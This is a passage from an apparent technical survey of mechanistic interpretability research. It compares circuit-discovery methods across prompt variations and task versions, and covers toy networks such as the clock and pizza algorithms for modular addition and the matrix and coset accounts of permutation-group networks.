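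Renaming the labels in the prompt had a larger effect. When "Premise" and "Hypothesis" also became "Statement A" and "Statement B", the overlap fell to 52.4%. For comparison, circuits for two different judging tasks overlapped by 24–49%.

The baseline also differs between models. Circuits of 100 edges from two halves of the MNLI data overlapped by 61.7% in Qwen2.5-7B but by only 30.7% in Gemma-3-27B. An overlap of 45% after some transformation would therefore suggest a different circuit in Qwen2.5-7B but not in Gemma-3-27B.

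To explain why a model's rating can conflict with its answer to a yes-or-no question about the same text, Feldhus and colleagues propose that the model forms one judgment and then passes it through separate parts for each answer format. They analyzed 17 heads in Gemma-3-12B on a grammatical acceptability task. Three were in both the rating and classification circuits, nine were only in the rating circuit, and five were only in the classification circuit. But circuits found from two halves of the rating data for this task overlapped by just 34.9%, so some heads would probably look specific to one half of the data even though the format was the same. Their experiments with patching activations between formats are better evidence for a shared judgment, because they don't depend on which edges a circuit search keeps.

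A better search can reduce this noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) proposes CEAP, which changes how EAP-IG combines the steps between two prompts. Suppose an edge's activation rises from 0 to 3 in the first step and from 3 to 4 in the second, and that each unit adds 1 to the logit difference in the first step and 5 in the second. The edge's true contribution is 3 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 8. EAP-IG multiplies the total change, 4, by the average gradient, 3, and gets 12, so it would rank this edge above one that contributes a steady 10. CEAP multiplies the change in each step by that step's gradient, so it gets 8 and ranks the two edges correctly.

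Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks contributions correctly when the contributions add up, as they only partly do in a transformer. They then drew four samples of 1,000 prompts each from a set of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. The circuits found with CEAP overlapped more than those found with EAP-IG, or about as much.

A good circuit can get a terrible faithfulness score on a single prompt, mostly because the score divides by the shift in the full model's output, which can be small. If a change of prompt shifts the full model's output by 0.50 and the circuit's by 0.44, faithfulness is 88%. If the shifts are 0.02 and 0.08, the circuit is also off by 0.06, but its faithfulness is 400%.

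### Name order, wording and language

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani and colleagues found that GPT-2 small can still solve the indirect object task when both names occur twice, although the published algorithm gives no answer for such prompts. The original circuit also kept working, and the model reused all of its heads, only adding some connections into those heads.

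So the circuit was more general than the algorithm meant to describe it. One reason may be that the circuit includes the duplicate-token heads only at the last "John". Ablating everything else also removes these heads' output at the second "Mary", the output that should make the algorithm fail.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for every prompt. Their method, ACC++, asks why a head attends from one token to another. If $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual streams at the two tokens and $\Omega$ is the head's query-key matrix, the attention score is

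$$x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_d \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

Each term in the sum compares one direction at the first token with one direction at the second. Franco and colleagues call what an earlier component writes along one of these directions a signal. They rank the signals by their effect on the attention weight and remove them one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become the edges of the circuit, and the method repeats for the heads that wrote them. The method needs no second prompt, but it doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal.

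Circuit similarity was measured as the share of edges and directions that circuits had in common. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear clusters, one for ABBA prompts and one for BABA prompts, and the 15 sentence templates made no clear difference within either cluster. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed more clusters, which were smaller and followed the prompts' wording rather than the ABBA or BABA pattern.

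In GPT-2 small, the name mover in layer 9, head 9 appeared in both ABBA and BABA circuits. Its combined input signals at the final token had a negative cosine similarity between typical circuits of the two kinds, so they pointed in partly opposite directions.

The negative similarity alone doesn't show that there are two mechanisms. The order swap reverses the position signal, and a single mechanism that writes this signal as +1 or −1 along one direction would produce opposite vectors. However, its circuits could contain the same edges and directions for both orders, in which case they would not form separate clusters. The clusters are therefore better evidence of a difference than the negative similarity.

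The circuits also suggest that the model may use different cues for the two prompt types. In a BABA prompt, where the right answer is the second name, four heads mark that name with a signal that a separate language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". The name mover then uses this signal to locate the name. In an ABBA prompt, where the right answer is the first name, the model being studied seems to rely on more general cues about parallel structure.

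A single mechanism could still mark only the second name and treat the first as the default, much as the agreement neurons in pythia-1b detect plurals but not singulars. The descriptions don't settle this. About 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that passed a statistical test, and Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive rather than conclusive.

They also traced the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in the multilingual model mGPT. The languages shared many components but fewer signals. Circuits clustered first by name order and then by language, and the distance between two languages' circuits correlated with their grammatical distance (r = 0.83). But this correlation rests on only six pairs of languages, which are not independent because each language appears in three of them.

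The wording can matter even more for agreement. When Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. They also found template-dependent circuits in Pythia-160M and for two other tasks. A task can have any number of templates, so they doubt anyone can find a complete circuit for it. Training with sparse weights, which makes circuits smaller, didn't clearly solve the problem.

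Sampling noise cannot easily explain an overlap near zero when circuits from the same group overlap so much. But redundant routes, like heads A and B in the earlier example, could still cause it if the wording determines which route scores higher.

### Transfer between versions of a task

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made 32 versions of four tasks by changing the syntax, the complexity or the kind of content. For example, they added a third person to the indirect object task or replaced the names with letters. In each of GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each version with 5% of the model's edges, then tested it on the other versions that differed in the same respect. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit did worse than the one found on the target version by more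 than the noise in the test prompts.

| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions, but 172 of the 272 individual transfers (63%) succeeded. These totals mostly describe entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the pairs.

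Rai and colleagues think the strongest evidence for different mechanisms comes from the seven pairs that failed in both directions. A one-way transfer is harder to interpret because the circuit for a harder version may include everything an easier version needs. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit from a group of three-number sums also handled two-number sums, but a circuit from the two-number sums didn't handle three-number sums.

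Edge overlap was a poor predictor of transfer and couldn't distinguish pairs that transferred both ways from those that transferred only one way. Median overlap was 0.54 for the first group, 0.55 for the second and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer at all.

The largest reported drop in faithfulness was on entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts listed objects and their boxes, as in "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C", and then asked what one box contained. A circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The circuits changed gradually with position, with overlaps of 0.60 to 0.76 between neighboring positions and 0.41 between the first and eighth.

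This is a little surprising because Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models rely on a group's position mainly at the two ends of a list. If the first and last objects use the same positional mechanism, we might expect their circuits to resemble each other more than either resembles a circuit for the middle. Perhaps the mechanism uses different connections for different positions, or perhaps a list of eight is too short to show the pattern they found with 20.

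Rai and colleagues also asked what a search returns if the dataset contains two mechanisms. They mixed addition and entity binding in equal parts and found one circuit for the mixture in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed equally | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture worked for both tasks, although neither task's own circuit worked for the other. All but 2% of its edges were also in one or both of those circuits. A single circuit with high faithfulness can therefore contain two mechanisms. This matters for the indirect object task, where researchers usually average over ABBA and BABA prompts before they choose the edges.

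The mixed circuit also did better on entity binding than the circuit found on entity binding alone, though both had the same number of edges. The search evidently doesn't find the best circuit of a given size, so when a circuit fails to transfer, a better search might have found one that does.

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues group the prompts by their edge scores before looking for circuits. The grouping completely separated prompts from different tasks. For the seven pairs that didn't transfer, it put most prompts from the two versions into different groups, and for four of those pairs the resulting circuits clearly divided the versions between them. For the other pairs, the grouping was not consistently better than a random split.

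### Rare and common words

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) changed only how common the words were and reached a different conclusion in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. In their main task, which is copying, the model sees five random words, a target word, ten more random words and the first five words again, and it has to output the target. All the words in a prompt come from the same frequency band, defined by how often they occur in the model's training data. The researchers used lower-case words and matched their lengths across four bands. In a fifth condition, they sampled words in proportion to their frequency.

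They ran ACDC three times per condition, with new words each time, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. At first sight, the circuits seemed specialized by word frequency. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were larger. In every model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. The gap was small, between 0.013 and 0.032, but larger than chance would explain. In Pythia-410m, for example, the overlap was 0.446 within bands and 0.430 between them.

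To test whether the difference mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. If edges found only with rare words were specialized for them, adding those edges should help mainly on rare words. In Pythia-1.4b, edges found in only one band raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band where they were found and by 0.733 on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by 0.010. The benefit on other bands was 81% to 97% of the benefit on the original one. These edges were also unstable, with only 1–2% appearing in all three runs.

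When several routes can do the same job, ACDC has to drop some of them, and a slight difference in a prompt's wording can determine which ones it keeps. The resulting difference between circuits has been called "phantom specialization".

The edges common to all five conditions weren't enough to do the task well. On their own, they recovered 71.4% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and 13.7% in the largest. Edges that appeared in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters.

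This second core could still contain two mechanisms, like the circuit for addition and entity binding. One edge could qualify by appearing in the two low-frequency bands and the mixed condition, and another by appearing in the two high-frequency bands and the mixed condition. The transfer between bands is stronger evidence for a single mechanism, because each circuit had to work without the other bands' edges.

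The researchers also patched the residual stream at the last token between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the patched-in target at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. But the patch worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410m, where the stream probably already contains the answer. So the experiment shows that the model stores rare and common answers in a compatible form, but it is weaker evidence about how the model finds them. Patching earlier, after the model has matched the repeated words but before it has copied the target, would test how it finds them more directly.

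Frequency did have one real effect. The models' predictions settled on rare answers later, typically 78–90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61–72% for common ones. The cause is unclear.

The results depend heavily on how one ablates the rest of the model. An edge-level test keeps only the connections that the search selected. A source-level test keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. If a head sends information to 30 later components and the search selected one of those connections, the source-level test also keeps the other 29. For the edges common to all five conditions, switching from the edge-level to the source-level test raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest. A very incomplete circuit can therefore look almost perfect. The effect can also be reversed, as it was when Miller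 and colleagues retested the circuit in GPT-2 small.

A failure to find different mechanisms means little unless the tests can detect them. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicates whether to copy a word from the prompt or give a memorized answer. In six of the seven models that learned both rules, copying depended on attention heads and memorized answers depended on MLPs. The researchers confirmed this by ablating each group of components.

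The same procedure then separated the two rules in all six models. The overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Adding the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other rule. So the tests can detect a large difference, but two mechanisms that both use attention and share most of their heads would be harder to tell apart.

A replication with subject-verb agreement gave similar results. The models chose between "is" and "are" for nouns from different frequency bands, with a second noun of the opposite number before the verb. Edges specific to one band were at least 94% as useful on the others. Only Pythia-410m had a statistically reliable advantage, of 1.9 percentage points, on the band its circuit came from. Circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger, so that part of the copying result may be specific to copying.

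### Whether the results conflict

| Study | Change to the prompt | Search | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feldhus and colleagues | Wording of the instruction | Position-aware attribution | Edge overlap | No larger than the difference between samples |
| Wu and colleagues | Sentence template | CEAP | Edge overlap | Almost none between two groups of templates |
| Franco and colleagues | Name order, wording, language | ACC++ | Overlap of edges and directions | Clusters by name order or wording |
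| Rai and colleagues | Syntax, complexity, content | EAP-IG | Transfer of the logit difference | Most pairs transfer in only one direction |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Word frequency | ACDC | Overlap, transfer of accuracy, patching | Different edges, broad transfer |

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the transformations. Replacing common words with rare ones in the copying task is close to a renaming, because every word gets a substitute and the relations between positions stay the same. Adding a third person or asking about the eighth object instead of the first changes what the model has to track. Even the order swap changes the position signal. So it makes sense that circuits transfer well between frequency bands and less well between the versions that Rai and colleagues made.

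The two groups also use different criteria for success. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for rarer words were correct 92.1% of the time on more common words, but circuits for more common words were correct only 71.7% of the time on rarer ones. Circuits in this model averaged about 88% on words from their own frequency band. Rai and colleagues would probably count such a pair as transferring in only one direction. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

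The scores aren't equivalent either. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the fully ablated model, which receives the counterfactual prompt, has −4. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.93 then has a logit difference of about 3.4, and one with 0.70 has 1.6. Both circuits give the right answer a higher logit than the counterfactual one, so counting right answers could miss the drop. At 0.27 the logit difference is about −1.8, and the wrong answer has the higher logit. Counting right answers would therefore probably detect the failure on the eighth object, but it might miss many of the smaller failures.

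The search method may also affect whether a circuit transfers. In models above 160 million parameters, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits limited to as many edges as ACDC had used kept only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC circuits. A weaker search might omit edges that matter little on one version of a task but a lot on another, so the circuit would fail to transfer even though the model uses the same mechanism for both. Repeating the transfer tests of Rai and colleagues with ACDC could show how often this happens, but ACDC is slow. Finding the 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, in models much smaller than Llama-3.1-8B.

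None of this explains away the clusters that Franco and colleagues found. But Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether circuits from one cluster work on prompts from the other. If the ABBA and BABA circuits in GPT-2 small each failed on the other's prompts at the edge level, that would be strong evidence for two mechanisms. If they transferred, the different signals could be different ways of producing the same result.

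### Positions, paraphrases and stability

ACDC and EAP usually keep or remove a connection at every token at once. If two versions of a task use the same connection at different tokens, their circuits look identical and may transfer better than they should. In 2025, Haklay and colleagues extended edge attribution to distinguish positions and include connections between different tokens. Feldhus and colleagues used this method for their judge circuits, because a model that compares two sentences has to move information between them.

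If a circuit's definition includes positions, we have to decide which positions correspond across prompts. The name movers read the answer from the first slot in an ABBA prompt and from the second slot in a BABA prompt. If we label positions by slot, the order swap changes the circuit even if the mechanism is the same. Labeling them by role, as "indirect object" and "subject", avoids this. Role labels also let us compare prompts of different lengths, but they assume part of the hypothesis we are testing.

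Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, use paraphrases to find the circuit in the first place. They average the model's gradients over several paraphrases of each prompt, which should cancel the effects of the wording and leave those of the task. They then look for directions that are consistent across prompts and rank heads and MLP matrices by their contribution to these directions. In GPT-2 small, the ten highest-ranked heads for the indirect object task were all known members of the circuit. But the method assumes that paraphrases share a mechanism. If they don't, averaging could combine two mechanisms into one ranking, just as the mixture of addition and entity binding produced one circuit.

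Another approach is to keep only the parts of a circuit that stay the same when the sample changes. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches on new samples and keeping the edges that most of the searches find. Certified Circuits, a 2026 method developed for image classifiers, runs the search on many random subsets of the data and keeps a component only if it can guarantee that adding or removing a limited number of examples would not change that decision. This protects against an unlucky sample but wouldn't help with a new template, which changes every prompt at once.

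In his 2025 work on circuit stability, Alan Sun treats the variation as information about the model. He found that how consistently a model uses the same circuit across inputs helps predict how well it generalizes. One could use this to look for weaknesses that a benchmark misses. But the copying experiments suggest that stability should be measured with some care. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21–27% of the edges from one frequency band appeared in all three searches, the lowest share of any model. Yet the model solved the task almost perfectly, and each circuit worked as well on another sample's prompts as on its own.

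## Different algorithms that pass the same symmetry tests

The copying circuits in Pythia-1.4b probably carry out one mechanism by different routes. Conversely, two networks can give the same answer to every prompt, before and after every transformation, and still use different algorithms. This is hard to establish in a language model because nobody can try every prompt. Researchers have therefore turned to small networks that do arithmetic, where the symmetries are exact and they can check every input.

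### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59. The answer stays the same if the two numbers are swapped, or if some amount is added to one and subtracted from the other. Adding the same amount to both numbers adds twice that amount to the answer. A network that is right on all 3,481 pairs passes every test of such symmetries, so we can't learn anything more about how it works from its answers.

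The two main algorithms start by placing the numbers on a circle. With 12 numbers instead of 59, the number $n$ is at an angle of $30n$ degrees. The *clock* algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the two angles. For 1 + 3, it adds 30° and 90° to get 120°, the angle for 4.

The *pizza* algorithm takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two points, which lies inside the circle, and doubles its angle. For 1 + 3, the midpoint is at 60°, and doubling gives 120°. For 6 + 10, which also equals 4 modulo 12, the midpoint is on the opposite side, at 240°. Doubling gives 480°, which is the same direction as 120°. The midpoints for each answer lie on one line through the center, and these lines cut the circle into slices.

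If $w$ is the angle between neighboring numbers, the two algorithms give a candidate answer $c$ the logits

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$
$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = |\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the center. It changes how strongly the pizza algorithm prefers the right answer:

| Sum | Answer | Clock logit for the answer | Midpoint's angle | Pizza logit for the answer |
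|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3 | 4 | 1 | 60° | 0.87 |
| 6 + 10 | 4 | 1 | 240° | 0.50 |
| 5 + 11 | 4 | 1 | none | 0 |

In the last row, the two numbers are opposite, so their midpoint is the center of the circle. The same is true of 1 + 7, whose answer is 8, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish the two sums. Since 59 is odd, no two of the 59 numbers on a circle are exactly opposite, but some come close. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually farther from opposite on another.

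The algorithms also need different operations. The clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm only needs absolute values, which two ReLU neurons can compute together. If the midpoint has length $r$ and angle $t$, then

$$|r\cos t| - |r\sin t| \approx r\cos 2t$$

and the same operation with $t - 45°$ in place of $t$ gives approximately $r\sin 2t$. For 1 + 3, the two results are −0.32 and 0.61, which are the coordinates of a point at about 117°. The nearest number is 4, at 120°.

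### Two finer symmetry tests

If we add 1 to $a$ and subtract 1 from $b$, neither algorithm's answer changes. The clock's logit for the right answer doesn't change either, but the pizza's does, because it depends on $a - b$. Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure called distance irrelevance, which they calculate from the logits of the right answers:

$$\frac{\text{average standard deviation among pairs with the same } a-b}{\text{standard deviation over all pairs}}$$

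An ideal pizza network scores 0, but the score is undefined for an ideal clock network because all its correct logits are equal and the formula divides zero by zero. The measure therefore relies on the imperfections of real clock networks, whose correct logits vary for reasons mostly unrelated to $a - b$.

Their other measure, gradient symmetricity, refines the test of exchanging the two numbers. It compares how a logit responds to small changes in each number's embedding by taking the cosine similarity of the two gradients. The pizza algorithm first adds the embeddings, so the gradients are the same and the similarity is 1. In the clock formula, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two numbers, which is 0.5 for 1 and 3, −0.5 for 6 and 10, and zero on average over all pairs. The small changes move the embeddings to points that don't correspond to any number, so the test can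 distinguish two algorithms that give the same answer for every pair of numbers.

A network with constant attention had a gradient symmetricity of 99.37% and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, while an ordinary one-layer transformer scored 33.36% and 0.85. Other evidence supports the interpretation that the first network uses the pizza algorithm and the second uses the clock algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the first network's embeddings, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula about 75%. The symmetry tests could distinguish these two networks, which give the same answers, only because they measured logits and gradients.

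The tests don't sort every network into either a clock or a pizza, though. As Zhong and colleagues gradually replaced ordinary attention with constant attention, some networks seemed to use a clock on some circles and a pizza on others. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles, and only 6% to 12% of deeper ones did. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which nobody had worked out at the time.

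It is also debatable whether clock and pizza are two algorithms. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) notes that all pairs of points on a circle form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which addition maps back to a circle. It hypothesizes that the two kinds of network divide this same map into different steps. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that neurons in both kinds respond at roughly regular intervals, such as every four numbers. It interprets both kinds as implementing an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from several remainders. These claims are compatible with the measurements of Zhong and colleagues. Whether the networks share an algorithm depends on how detailed our description of the intermediate steps is.

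### Matrices or cosets

In another well-studied task, a network receives two permutations, or rearrangements, of five items and has to output the single permutation equivalent to applying one after the other. The 120 possible permutations form a group. Two research teams trained the same kind of network, with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, on this task and came to different conclusions about what it had learned.

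Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained it with representations. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each permutation $a$, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. It is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller representations. The *sign* representation has just one number per permutation, which is 1 if the permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The *standard* representation has 4 × 4 matrices. On this account, the network works in three steps:

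1. Look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$, the matrix of the combined permutation.
3. For each candidate answer $c$, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes $c$ and take the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is highest when the two permutations cancel out, so the right answer gets the highest logit.

For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and these steps are the clock algorithm.

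In the main network, traces from the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix. Removing the part of the hidden layer that matched the standard representation's matrix for $ab$ raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. However, training runs with the same architecture and task learned different sets of representations.

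Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found no evidence that the network multiplied matrices, except for the one-number sign representation. They explained the network's computation with cosets instead. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, and its cosets are equal-sized sets that divide up the whole group. For example, the 24 permutations that put item 5 in first place form a coset.

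One of their examples is a neuron that checks whether the answer belongs to this coset. The permutation applied first moves item 5 to some place, and the second moves whatever is in some place to first place. If the two places are the same, item 5 ends up first. The neuron gives each place a score:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score if the first permutation moves item 5 there | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
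| Score if the second permutation takes its item from there | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The scores add up to zero exactly when the places match. ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so a single neuron outputs zero for a match and for some mismatches. A second neuron with the opposite signs fixes this, because the two outputs add up to the absolute value of the sum. There are 25 such checks, one for each pair of item and place, and their results identify the permutation.

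Much of the evidence fits both accounts. The trace of a standard matrix is the number of items that the permutation leaves in place, minus one. The trace in step 3 is therefore the number of items that $ab$ and $c$ put in the same place, minus one. That number of items is also the number of cosets of this kind that $ab$ and $c$ share. The right answer scores 4 either way, and an answer that differs from it by one swap scores 2, so we can't tell from logits that match the trace whether the network multiplied matrices or counted cosets.

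Stander and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that only cosets would explain. Most neurons took nearly constant values on the cosets of some subgroup. When they replaced every ReLU with an absolute value, the average loss fell from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$, as expected if pairs of neurons had been approximating absolute values. Accuracy was 0% when they reversed the signs of only the left or only the right inputs, and 100% when they reversed both, as they had predicted.

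### An attempt to unify and verify the readings

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that both teams had described real properties of the neurons but not how the neurons work together. The standard matrices shuffle a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. Suppose a neuron's value is how far one of these vectors points in a fixed direction after a matrix acts on it. That value is a combination of the matrix's entries, as Chughtai and colleagues found. It also depends only on which of the five vectors results, so it is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found. A function can have one of these properties without the other, but any function with both has this form.

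A full set of such neurons has one for each of the 25 pairs of vectors. Together they make the output equivariant in each input separately: rearranging the items once more at the end, for example, rearranges the answer in the same way. This symmetry makes it possible to check the explanation cheaply:

1. Build an idealized version of the network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer's logit exceeds the others. By symmetry this margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so one pair is enough.
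3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin exceeds this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Using their explanation, they proved a lower bound on accuracy of nearly 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others, in roughly a third of the time it takes to try every input. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network. This result doesn't refute the coset explanation, because the proof had to assume the worst case for everything the explanation didn't specify.

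All 100 networks had both properties that the earlier teams reported, but in 45 of them the neurons didn't combine as the new explanation requires, for example because some pairs of vectors were missing. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network where the coset explanation could not be right, and got results in the same direction. Passing these interventions was therefore weak support for the coset explanation, although failing them could have refuted it.

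### Two groups with the same traces

Because the earlier evidence relied heavily on traces, a 2026 experiment compared two groups of 104 elements whose representations have identical traces. The *dihedral* group consists of the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon with 52 sides. The *dicyclic* group has different subgroups. For instance, every reflection of the polygon is its own inverse, but the dicyclic group has only one such element besides the identity. If a network relies on cosets, the two groups might produce different patterns in its activations even though their matrix traces agree.

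The experiment trained the same one-layer transformer on both groups and used a linear classifier to read cosets from its activations. The classifier did no better than a control that used only the representations the network had learned, with an average difference of −0.055 for the dihedral group and −0.044 for the dicyclic group. A second test measured how much better full matrices explained the logits than traces alone. The gain in $R^2$ was 0.074 for one group and 0.055 for the other, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.25).

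The groups did differ in how hard they were to learn. The dihedral group generalized to new inputs in 35 of 38 training runs, after about 20,000 epochs on average. The dicyclic group did so in 29 runs, after about 40,000 epochs. Neither account had predicted this difference. The dihedral group was also easier to learn in a smaller experiment with fully connected networks, and both null results appeared there too.

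The null result on cosets is weaker than it looks. The classifier covered only normal subgroups, whose left and right cosets are the same. In the circuits Stander and colleagues described, every subgroup except the even permutations has different left and right cosets, and the neurons depend on that difference. If the neurons have both properties, as Wu and colleagues found, coset information should also add nothing to what the representations already provide. The result therefore fits the unified account and gives no particular support to matrix multiplication. It also comes from a single pair of groups with small matrices. A group with 5 × 5 matrices would be a better test, but the network trained on one had not generalized after a million epochs.

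### Counting the explanations that fit

Some networks are so small that one can list every candidate explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) does this for XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Swapping the inputs leaves the answer unchanged, and flipping one input flips the answer. These symmetries don't determine how to compute the answer. One algorithm checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, while another looks for either of the two cases in which only one is true.

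One study took a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, removed every possible combination of parts, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways that fit the activations.

They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where each algorithm's variables could be. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, with some for each algorithm, so they could not tell from the swaps which algorithm the network used, or where.

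These counts overstate the variety, because adding a harmless connection to a circuit produces another circuit. But adding neurons doesn't solve the problem, and the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would solve the problem, since a quite different explanation might need only one more neuron.

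### Equivalent codes that look different

Comparing a network's activations with those of a network we already understand might exclude some of these explanations. A common method, representational similarity analysis, takes the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs in each network and compares the resulting tables. Rotating all the activations together leaves the dot products unchanged, so the rotating coordinates that Lutz and colleagues describe would not affect the result.

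*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that a symmetry of the inputs can make the results of such analyses misleading. In the paper's smallest example, the input is a direction on a circle, and four neurons have preferred directions 90° apart. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. The only free choice is $\varphi$, the preferred direction of the first neuron.

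If $\varphi = 0°$, an input at 0° gives the activations (1, 0, 0, 0) and an input at 90° gives (0, 1, 0, 0), with a dot product of 0. If $\varphi = 45°$, the same inputs give (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), with a dot product of 0.5. The tables for inputs at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12&0&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&1&\tfrac12&0\\0&\tfrac12&1&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&0&\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}$$

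In general, the dot product for neighboring inputs is $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$. In the first table, each input seems to have its own neuron, and in the second, neighboring inputs overlap.

Yet both codes contain the same information. Neurons 1 and 3 respond most strongly to opposite directions, so the difference between their activations gives one coordinate of the input. Neurons 2 and 4 give the other coordinate in the same way. This works for every $\varphi$, as long as the readout accounts for the rotation.

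Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that codes related by a symmetry of the inputs do equally well on every task that respects the symmetry. The table stays the same for all inputs only if the symmetry acts on the activations as a rotation or reflection, and here it doesn't. If some directions are special, for example because a task requires recognizing upright objects, the codes may not do equally well, and the difference between their tables may matter.

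### Comparing explanations without stating them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two models share an explanation without first finding out what it is. They count two explanations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Their test, called Congruity, works roughly like this:

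1. Make a variant of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its explanation the same.
2. Check whether each model's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model, allowing for linear transformations.
3. Repeat this $n$ times and let $s$ be the total number of times a model was closer to its own variant.

The score is $1 - |s/n - 1|$. There are two comparisons per round, so if each model is always closer to its own variant, $s/n$ is 2 and the score is 0. If the comparisons come out like coin tosses, $s/n$ is 1 and so is the score.

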